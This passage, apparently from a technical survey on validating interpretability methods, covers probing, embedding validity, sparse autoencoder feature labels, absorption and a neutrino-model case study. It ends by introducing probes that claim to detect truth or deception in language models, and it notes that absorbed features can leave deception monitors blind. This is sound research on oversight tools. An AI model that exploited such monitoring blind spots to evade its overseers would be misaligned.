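| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, yet removing this information from BERT's last layer did not lower its accuracy at predicting hidden words. This is good evidence that a layer can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. The finding applies only to the last layer, because removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did lower accuracy.

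Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal (about 0.09 in absolute value), but six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated. The properties that had more directions removed also always showed more damage. Randomly removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in this layer of BERT does nearly as much harm as removing grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance, because the amounts removed differ so much.

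In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activations for that label and for all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the labels. The table shows word accuracy after each removal, with accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy before any removal was 94.1 per cent.

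| Property | Repeated probes | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this replication, the original method failed its control for two of the three properties because random removal hurt performance more than removing the property did. The newer methods give stronger evidence that the model uses the properties, but they show a much smaller effect. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information lowers performance by 23 to 29 points, compared with 82 in the original study.

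Removing a property also removes anything else that linearly predicts its labels. To check for this, both studies gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output stage. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy rose to about 97 per cent for all three properties, so the labels were enough to make up for whatever was lost. The check is somewhat easy to pass, since Elazar and colleagues found that adding the labels and retraining improves even an intact model by three or four points.

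The kinds of errors a model makes after a concept is removed are better evidence of whether the concept was named correctly. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from BERT and had it predict hidden words, its accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. In some sentences, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Losing part-of-speech information would produce errors like these, whereas general damage would be less likely to affect mainly function words.

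### Survey questions and four kinds of validity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. In *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022) treated a person's understanding of a survey question as the construct and the embedding as its measure. They generated 5,436 questions from templates to find pairs that differed only in topic or only in form. For example, "How good is the state of health services in your country?" has counterparts about medical services and religious services, and there are versions of each that begin "Do you agree that".

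The study compared seven pretrained embeddings. FastText and GloVe assign each word a fixed vector, and the study averaged these vectors. BERT, tested in two sizes, takes context into account. Two versions of Sentence-BERT and the Universal Sentence Encoder produce embeddings for whole sentences.

**Content validity** is how well a measure covers the relevant aspects of its construct. To test it, Fang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a question's length, form, topic and broad type, such as "feelings" or "rights", from its embedding. They compared the results with a baseline embedding built from a random vector for each word. They gave the training and test questions different lengths so that the probes couldn't use length to predict the other properties. The random vectors also produced perfect scores on topic, so they made that task harder by having the probe match a question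 to a related topic, such as "the importance of success" for "the importance of achievement".

**Convergent and discriminant validity** came from cosine similarity. A question should be closer to one on a similar topic than to one on a dissimilar topic:

cos(question, similar) − cos(question, dissimilar) > 0.

A survey question should also be closer to a question on the same topic in a different form than to one on a dissimilar topic in the same form. This corresponds to Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, with the form of the question as the method.

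**Predictive validity** is how well a measure predicts something it ought to predict. The test here was to predict how 2,204 British respondents to the European Social Survey answered questions that were absent from the training data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, made the predictions from the embedding and the respondent's background.

In the table, a dash marks embeddings with no consistent advantage for the expected question.

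| Embedding | Topic probe (%) | Form probe (%) | Similar topic closer (%) | Same topic closer despite new form (%) | Correlation with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors (best of three) | 54.8 | 74.2 | – | – | 0.338 |
| fastText | 71.1 | 65.6 | – | – | 0.356 |
| GloVe | 90.8 | 64.2 | – | – | 0.347 |
| BERT, base | 81.5 | 94.4 | – | – | 0.411 |
| BERT, large | 73.9 | 90.8 | – | – | 0.378 |
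| Sentence-BERT, DistilRoBERTa | 91.6 | 77.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 0.374 |
| Sentence-BERT, MPNet | 92.9 | 80.5 | 96.8 | 97.9 | 0.406 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 90.3 | 85.3 | 95.4 | 87.2 | 0.386 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the two Sentence-BERT models and the Universal Sentence Encoder did best overall. But no embedding beat random word vectors at identifying a question's broad type, so there was no evidence that any of them represented broad type beyond the individual words.

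Fang and colleagues were surprised that Sentence-BERT did as well on the comparison across forms as on the simpler one. This may be because two questions on the same topic share the words that name it. A method that only counts words, giving rare ones more weight, passed the comparison across forms 94.5 per cent of the time, but it did poorly when the similar topic used a different word. Passing the simpler comparison is therefore better evidence that an embedding captures meaning.

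The predictions are less impressive when compared with their baseline. Predicting each respondent's average answer gives a correlation of 0.187, and the best embedding raises it to 0.411. Random word vectors achieve about two thirds of that gain, reaching 0.338.

The base version of BERT predicted answers best and its form was easiest to read, but it failed both similarity tests. Fang and colleagues suspect that cosine similarity is unsuited to BERT. Cosine similarity combines all the dimensions in a fixed way, whereas a probe or random forest can pick out the useful ones. The same activations can therefore give a valid score when read with one method but not with another, so a claim of validity has to specify the method.

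### Four concepts with controlled correlations

Fang and colleagues evaluated whole embeddings, but an explanation usually refers to a single feature. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Aaron Mueller and colleagues tested individual features on sentences from a grammar that labels each sentence for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. They generated more than 380,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences.

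The researchers varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science from 0 to 1 in the training sentences. The two concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences, so testing would show whether a "science" feature had partly learned positive sentiment.

Mueller and colleagues extracted features from the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using supervised probes and four kinds of sparse autoencoder. The ReLU type penalises the total strength of the active features, and the Top-K type keeps only a fixed number of the strongest. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. The sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences in activations between two sentences. The researchers also tested public autoencoders trained on ordinary text.

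The mean correlation coefficient measures convergent validity:

MCC = (1/n) Σ r(fⱼ, zⱼ),

where n is the number of concepts, fⱼ is the feature that correlates best with concept zⱼ in the training sentences, and r is their correlation in the test sentences. For a concept such as sentiment, they score each value separately and average the results.

Two more scores start from a table of how much a probe for each concept relies on each feature. Disentanglement is calculated along a feature's row and completeness down a concept's column:

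Dᵢ = 1 − H(row i), Cⱼ = 1 − H(column j).

H is the entropy of the importance shares in that row or column, scaled to be 0 when one entry has all the importance and 1 when all entries have equal shares. Disentanglement is a discriminant score for features, and a feature that matters equally for two of the four concepts scores 0.5. A concept that depends equally on 10 of 100 features has a completeness of 0.5.

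Every kind of autoencoder scored high on disentanglement, meaning that most features responded to only one concept, but low on completeness, because each concept was spread over many features. Probes restricted to a few features improved as that number rose to about ten, and with ReLU autoencoders they improved beyond that. A single "science" feature therefore captures only part of what the model represents about science.

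Supervised probes had the highest MCC by a wide margin. Their scores and SpADE's held up until the training correlation exceeded 0.5, after which most methods did worse. The shift autoencoder's score stayed steady until the correlation reached 1, when nothing in the training data distinguished the two concepts.

### What the scores can miss

These scores need validating too. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether standard scores detect known faults in artificial features. MCC can approach 1 for features that mix concepts if the concepts are correlated. For example, if a feature is the sum of two concepts with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, its correlation with each concept is √((1 + ρ)/2). This is 0.71 when ρ is 0, as with the blend of pole angle and angular velocity, but 0.97 when ρ is 0.9.

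MCC also rises by chance when there are many features to choose from. With m random features and n samples, MCC is roughly √(2 ln m / n), or about 0.14 for 10,000 features and 1,000 sentences. Mueller and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing features on the training sentences and scoring them on separate sentences with uncorrelated concepts.

Their disentanglement result is less secure. Joshi and colleagues found that the disentanglement score can be perfect even when nine of ten concepts are missing from the features. Here, probes could recover all four concepts from the full set of features, so none were missing. But the score can also be too high for features that mix concepts when there are more features than concepts, as in a sparse autoencoder.

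### Steering one concept and moving others

If most features respond to one concept, changing a feature might be expected to change only that concept. To find out, Mueller and colleagues chose one feature for each concept value and set it to five times its highest training value. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every value. Their steering selectivity for a feature is

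|change in the target value| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|.

A score of 1 means the target moves as much as all the others combined, and the score has no upper limit. The table shows results for a training correlation of 0.1.

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, average | Pythia-70M, best | Gemma-2-2B, average | Gemma-2-2B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
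| Top-K | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Steering usually moved the target concept in the intended direction, but it also moved other concepts. The other concepts have about eight values in total, so a selectivity of 0.30 means the average side effect was about 1/(0.30 × 8), or 42 per cent, of the intended effect. Raising the training correlation to 0.9 made little difference in most cases, so confounded training data do not explain the side effects.

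The final-layer probes are unlikely to be the cause, because each was accurate for its own concept and at chance for the others. However, those checks used ordinary sentences, and setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may produce activations that the probes misclassify. Some side effects could also be legitimate. If scientific writing uses the passive more often than other writing, a model that has learned this might reasonably assign a higher probability to passives once the text becomes scientific.

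Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00. They take this as a sign that the features act on separate parts of the activation space, but the evidence is weak because effects also add up whenever the output responds roughly linearly. If the log-odds are w·h, adding steering vectors a and b to the activations h changes them by w·a + w·b, even if a and b point in the same direction.

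### Why a good reading can be a bad intervention

A small example shows how a perfectly discriminating measure can still produce side effects. Suppose that science s and positive sentiment p vary independently, and that the activations are

h = s(1, 0) + p(0.6, 0.8).

The science probe (1, −0.75) recovers s exactly and is uncorrelated with p, and the sentiment probe (0, 1.25) recovers p exactly. Adding the science probe's direction to h to steer the model raises the science reading by 1.56 but lowers the sentiment reading by 0.94, a side effect 60 per cent as large as the intended effect. Adding (1, 0) instead would change only the science reading.

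The probe's reading is accurate because it subtracts sentiment's contribution to the activations. Discriminant validity depends on how a score varies across ordinary sentences, whereas steering may move the activations in a way that no ordinary change of concept does. A sparse autoencoder has separate directions for reading and writing, so it avoids this problem if its decoder has found the direction (1, 0), though the reading scores don't guarantee that it has.

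Later layers matter too, because they determine how a change affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives features in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both use a list of the 20 words that a feature's direction most strongly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that appear on this list. The output score measures how much boosting the feature raises the probability of the listed words.

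Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school". Another had an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81, and boosting it moderately produced fluent text about hair. Names based on the inputs that activate a feature may therefore poorly describe how it affects the model's output.

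Discarding features with low output scores raised the number of intended words per generated passage from about 0.5 to more than 1.1. That test is partly circular, since it counts the same words that define the output score. The same filter also raised the score on AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer.

Mueller and colleagues chose features for steering in two ways, by correlation with the concept and by estimated effect on the output. Choosing by estimated effect produced larger changes in the target but slightly lower selectivity. Testing whether a feature changes its own concept is a convergent test, so the experimenter still has to measure the effects on other concepts.

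Similar mismatches appear in studies of less artificial tasks. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction perfectly separated real cases from fake ones in a hallucination test (AUC 1.000), but the direction that changed the model's behaviour separated them with an AUC of only about 0.7. For output format, a single direction both separated the cases and changed the behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined language models' failures on medical questions and found no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it. Erasing the concept also lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the concept shared directions with information the model needed.

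*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found the reverse in function vectors, which are directions that make a language model carry out a particular task. Many of them worked even at layers where the answer could not be read by translating the activations into the model's vocabulary. In five of ten such cases tested, a nonlinear probe recovered the answer, with a control task to guard against memorising, so half of these apparent mismatches came from the method of reading.

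## Named features from sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, the features of a sparse autoencoder have no names until someone names them. A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers usually have another language model write the labels.

### How a feature gets its label

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure to label features and score the labels. They collected up to 15 passages on which a feature was most active and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, for a short label such as "math expressions". They then gave the label to a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini, along with 50 passages that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 random passages that did not. The label's score was the share of passages for which this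 copy correctly predicted whether the feature was active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a 2023 version in which the model predicts how active the feature is, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

The correlation between predicted and actual strengths reveals little about weak activations, because strong ones dominate it. Suppose a feature is tested on 1,000 passages. Its strength is 10 in ten passages about coffee, 1 in 40 passages about other things, and 0 in the rest. Predicting 10 for coffee and 0 for everything else gives a correlation of 0.98, even though the label "coffee" is wrong for 40 of the 50 passages on which the feature is active.

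The test with 50 active and 50 random passages gives weak activations more influence, but it rarely distinguishes between rival labels. If a feature responds to the letters "coff", the labels "coffee" and "words beginning with coff" lead to the same prediction for almost every passage. If one active passage mentions a coffin, "coffee" scores 99 per cent and the correct label scores 100. Labels that are too broad also score well. If a feature responds only to coffee, the label "hot drinks" would lose points only if some of the random passages mentioned tea or cocoa.

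Ronge and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each layer, and found features that were also active on text their labels didn't describe. One feature, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fit its label. It was active on English, German and Japanese text about coffee, and more active the more closely a sentence concerned coffee. Strengthening it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with "coffee". But another feature, labeled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labeled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on the exposure setting of a camera.

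In the coffin example, steering affected the words on which the feature was active, regardless of its label. A steering test that used only sentences about coffee would therefore have supported the wrong label. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so they cannot estimate how common such errors are.

### Absorption

A label based on the inputs that activate a feature can also hide inputs that should activate it but don't. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using a concept anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B and looked for the autoencoder feature closest to each probe.

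One feature in the third layer looked like a good measure of "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S words it finds, was 0.81. But it was inactive on the word "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A more specific feature for "short" was active instead.

The specific feature had taken over the general one's role. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly on "short". It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activations as the general feature usually did. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its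 direction that matched the probe, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

They call this absorption and trace it to the penalty on feature strengths. Suppose the activations for "short" are a + b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and the word itself. An autoencoder can rebuild a + b from two features of strength 1, for a total penalty of 2, or from a single feature with direction (a + b)/√2 and strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Because "short" always starts with S, both reconstructions are perfect, and training favours the single feature for its lower penalty. The "starts with S" feature must then stay off for "short".

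Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations built from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder's latent for the general feature switched off exactly when both were present.

"A is for Absorption" measured absorption in hundreds of public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and in several that its team trained on other models. It counted a case only if every feature for a word's first letter was inactive, a linear probe still identified the letter correctly, and one other feature that pointed partly along the probe's direction had a much larger effect than the rest. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested and was more common in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in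 which several features share the absorbed direction or the general feature is only weakly active.

These errors are systematic, so the correction for attenuation, which assumes random noise, cannot fix them. They matter most when someone treats an inactive feature as evidence that a concept is absent, for example when monitoring a model for bias or deception. They can also distort tests of whether a model uses a concept. Ablating the general feature would not affect how the model spells "short", because the feature is already off for that word, even though the model still uses the "starts with S" direction to spell it.

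### Features from different training runs

If a feature is a real unit of the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared across seeds. They found similar disagreement across three language models, two datasets and several types of autoencoder. ReLU autoencoders were more stable than Top-K ones, even with similar numbers of active features.

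A post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reports a higher overlap, about 53 per cent, between two Top-K autoencoders, and the overlap fell as the dictionaries grew. Many of the features found in only one dictionary were interpretable, so a label can describe such a feature accurately even though the feature's existence is weak evidence that the model represents the concept as a separate unit.

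Some of the disagreement between runs may be less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a 2026 study of seed dependence, found that unstable features lie in regions of activation space that different runs do reproduce. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another finds (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The runs share no features, but both pairs span the same plane, so a claim about the plane would hold in both runs even though a claim about one direction would not. The study also found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions, whereas unstable ones respond mainly to rare surface patterns in the text.

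Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a stronger defence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, usually produced no shared features and never more than 15 per cent.

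These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent if a small dictionary contains mainly common features and a large one contains many rare ones. The two sides disagree more clearly about what happens to general features as a dictionary grows. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, and recovered both general and specific features best with their two largest sizes, 65,536 and 131,072. A general feature sometimes disappeared at a medium size and returned at a larger one. Peng and colleagues stress that the number of active features must be suitable, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two groups also studied different models.

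Another response is to improve how feature strengths are estimated. A standard autoencoder estimates all the strengths for an input in a single step. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead solve a small optimisation problem for each input. Across two vision and two language models, this raised agreement between runs with different random seeds by 17.6 per cent for feature directions and 35.9 per cent for feature strengths, over the average of six types of autoencoder. In artificial data with known features, a method's agreement between seeds correlated with how accurately it recovered those features, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths.

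Their artificial features occurred independently of one another, though, so absorption could not arise. Absorption results from the autoencoder's training objective, not its random seed, so separate runs could well agree on a "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on "short". Agreement between seeds is a form of reliability, and it doesn't show that a feature's name is correct.

### Ordinary probes and the case for discovery

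When a concept already has labels, an ordinary probe usually measures it better than an autoencoder feature does. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that the features can do worse than linear probes on labelled concepts. Chanin and colleagues also found that none of the Gemma autoencoders they tested matched the probes at identifying first letters.

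Sparse autoencoder dictionaries often spread a concept over several features, as they did with the sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Korznikov and colleagues tested concepts such as sentiment, profession and programming language. A classifier using the best single feature for each concept averaged 72 per cent accuracy, and one using the best five averaged 85 per cent.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues reply that probes and autoencoders have different purposes. A probe learns from labels and can combine every activation, so it should predict a known concept more accurately. But someone has to name the concept before training the probe, whereas an autoencoder can draw attention to something nobody thought to look for. On this view, a discovered feature is useful if it suggests a hypothesis that researchers can test by other means, possibly with a probe, even if the feature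 itself is not an accurate detector.

This is a reasonable defence of using autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but it does not justify the labels. Calling a discovered feature "sarcasm" makes a claim about a familiar concept, and that claim needs the same evidence as any other. The defence also depends on how many of the hypotheses survive testing, which few studies report.

### Random baselines

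Chance matches are more likely in a large dictionary, so autoencoders might get good scores simply because of their size. To find out how much this matters, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which some parts kept their random initial values:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the direction that each feature adds to the activations stays random.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stay random, although the threshold for activation can change.
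- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.

The table shows results for one type of autoencoder with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations. In the editing test, the goal is to change one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

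| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy, best feature | Accuracy, best five features | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In 30 comparisons across models, layers and types of autoencoder, the fully trained version was significantly better than the baselines 21 times at identifying concepts and 20 times at editing, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the baselines match it. The baselines still come surprisingly close on some tests. The best feature with a frozen decoder achieves 87 per cent of the trained version's improvement over the 50 per cent accuracy expected from guessing. A single feature that identifies a concept with 70 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence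 that the autoencoder has found that concept.

The editing scores are less alarming. Each score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the chosen fact and would always preserve the others. Above that baseline, the frozen decoder achieves only about a quarter of the trained version's improvement. In a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test gave no evidence that even the trained features were useful for editing.

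The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained version at editing, but its directions are not really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any perpendicular direction of length 1. It can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a meaningful direction, while two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Soft-frozen features could have learned a great deal within the 0.8 limit.

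The frozen encoder is the most relevant comparison for labels, because a label describes the inputs that activate a feature. Soft-frozen features averaged a label score of 0.88, close to the 0.90 of fully trained ones, but their encoders had learned normally. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. That would still be about 22,000 features in a dictionary this size, enough for someone showing only the best examples to make a dictionary with random input weights look impressive.

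Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained autoencoders with dictionaries of the same size. When every direction was equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, Top-K, recovered 99.9 per cent, so recovery was possible. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, Top-K recovered 43 per cent and the other types 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common.

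An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well without finding the right features, but this failure is avoidable. Choi and colleagues' method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 of their own artificial settings. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

### Testing labels in a neutrino model

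Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues carried out one of the more thorough validations of named features. They studied PolarBERT, a network that estimates the direction from which a neutrino reached IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises the light pulses that IceCube's sensors record in each event as 256 numbers, and its final component, the direction head, uses them to calculate the direction. The autoencoder represented this summary with 1,024 features, of which 16 were active on average.

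The study divided a million simulated events into five separate sets. One was used to train the autoencoder, another to check its reconstructions, and the other three to find candidate features, test them and intervene on them. This kept any label from being confirmed on the events that had suggested it.

The search concerned two kinds of event, clean and auxiliary-dominated. IceCube marks a pulse as "auxiliary" if it did not fully digitise it, and such pulses are more likely to be noise. Clean events contain hardly any of them, and auxiliary-dominated events contain little else. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues list 13 leading candidates, seven for clean events and six for auxiliary-dominated ones. Only two reached the required AUC of 0.75 on the discovery events.

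The researchers next tested selectivity. Auxiliary-dominated events also tend to be dimmer, so a feature that seems to measure cleanness may measure brightness instead. The researchers matched the two groups of events on the number of pulses, the total charge (a measure of brightness), the number of non-auxiliary pulses and the neutrino's true direction, then recalculated the AUC. Both leading candidates passed. A third had missed the 0.75 threshold but passed the matched test, so they kept it as a secondary feature. They rejected nine candidates and kept one more for further study without accepting a label for it.

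One of the rejected candidates shows why labels based on the strongest activations need this test. Among the 1 per cent of events that activated it most, clean events were 15 times as common as in the whole sample. The same was true of the best "clean" feature, so a person or language model looking at each feature's top examples would probably have given both the same label. After matching, the rejected feature's AUC was 0.51, close to chance.

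The table shows the results of the remaining tests for the three accepted features. The final column shows in how many of the four independently trained dictionaries a corresponding feature passed every matched comparison that could be made.

| Label | AUC, new events | Lowest AUC after matching | Change in direction error when removed | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean event | 0.91 | 0.79 | +0.03° | 3 |
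| Clean event (secondary) | 0.69 | 0.84 | +0.02° | 3 |
| Auxiliary activity | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.00° | 1 |

The label "bright, clean event" names both properties because, even among clean events, the feature separated bright events from dim ones with an AUC of 0.82. Neither "clean" nor "bright" alone would describe it accurately. A cart-pole feature might similarly combine angle and angular velocity.

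The evidence for "auxiliary activity" is weaker. The researchers could not match events on the number of non-auxiliary pulses because the two groups hardly overlap on it, so they could not make what may have been the hardest comparison for this feature. The feature also passed in only one of the four dictionaries.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found further support by changing the input. When they added artificial auxiliary pulses to events, the auxiliary feature became more active and the bright, clean feature less active. Borsboom and colleagues' account of validity requires this kind of evidence.

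### A feature that one output uses and another ignores

None of the three accepted features affected PolarBERT's estimates of direction. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the estimated direction by 56 degrees, but removing the bright, clean feature changed the average error by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features that were active equally often. Removing a family of 194 features that became less active as auxiliary pulses increased had no noticeable effect either, so the result does not depend on testing one feature at a time. Writing clean-event values into auxiliary events did not change the estimates.

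Removing the candidate without an accepted label, by contrast, increased the direction error by about 13.5 degrees, and making it stronger or weaker than normal also worsened the estimates. Its average activity rose with brightness, but its activity on a single event was a poor guide to whether that event was bright or dim. The researchers also trained dictionaries to preserve the direction estimates. Two of these contained 16 and 11 features that affected the estimates, but none passed the tests for any named concept.

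They then trained a new component, the uncertainty head, to predict the size of the direction error from the same summary. Removing the bright, clean feature raised the predicted error by about 36 per cent, and the prediction rose in all four dictionaries, as expected. Removing the auxiliary feature lowered the prediction by about 6 per cent, but the effect reached the required size in only one of the three dictionaries that had such a feature. They tested the secondary clean feature only together with the bright, clean one, and it added very little.

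Of the 13 candidates, two passed the association threshold and three received a label. None of those three affected the output PolarBERT was trained to produce. Two affected the new output, one of them consistently. A physicist who used the feature for how clean an event looks to explain PolarBERT's direction estimates would be wrong, even though the feature's name is well supported. The same explanation would be partly right for the uncertainty estimates.

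Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a feature's effects also vary with context in a language model. They removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many different prompts and compared how the model's scores for the next word changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features linked to facts, such as the country a city is in, more often produced changes that shared some structure across prompts. Features involved in copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt produced scattered changes, presumably because the right output depends on what the prompt contains. A single successful steering example therefore shows little about what a feature does in other contexts.

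The neutrino study is also a small test of the case for discovery. Without choosing a concept in advance, the researchers found 207 features whose average activity rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's vertical angle, and 61 that varied with its horizontal direction. None of these features survived the matched tests, and none showed the sixfold pattern that the detector's hexagonal layout might produce. The most useful discovery was probably the unnamed feature that the direction estimates depend on. A probe for a named concept would likely have missed it, but nobody yet knows what it measures.

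### Unstated assumptions in causal claims

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues could reject the obvious explanation of PolarBERT's behaviour because they tested use separately from measurement. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make causal claims without stating what would have to be true for their evidence to support them. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions. For a claim that an autoencoder feature causes some behaviour, Lin and Liu list four:

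- the dictionary recovers the model's own features, not one of many equally good alternatives;
- the features do not break down into simpler ones;
- each feature corresponds to a single concept;
- the dictionary includes everything that matters causally.

The experiments on training seeds are relevant to the first of these, and absorption and the coffin example are relevant to the third. Lin and Liu also cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and that features from larger dictionaries could break down into combinations of others.

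Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers, three of them about sparse autoencoders or close relatives. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three included a partial sensitivity check. Five papers, including all three on autoencoders, treated a good score, such as a large ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without explaining why. Only two clearly separated the question of whether a method scored well from whether the causal claim was justified, and both mainly criticised existing methods.

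Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did all the coding, so these counts do not show how common the problem is. Their larger audit found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not tell whether the full texts had one. The number of papers that used a score in place of an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

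A dedicated section is also a poor test of whether researchers have dealt with their assumptions. The neutrino paper doesn't have one, but it repeats its tests with four dictionaries, tries dictionaries trained for a different purpose, and removes whole families of features in case the information was spread out. None of the ten papers includes a test that could have contradicted an assumption, which is the more serious finding.

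## Truth and deception in language models

A simulator records how bright each neutrino event was, but nothing records what a language model believes or intends. Researchers have nevertheless trained probes that they call detectors of "truth", "lies" or "deception". The score from such a probe could reflect any of at least five properties of a statement:

- It is true.
- The model finds the words probable, given the preceding text.
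- Most people believe it.
- It suits a role that the model is playing.
- The model means to mislead someone with it.

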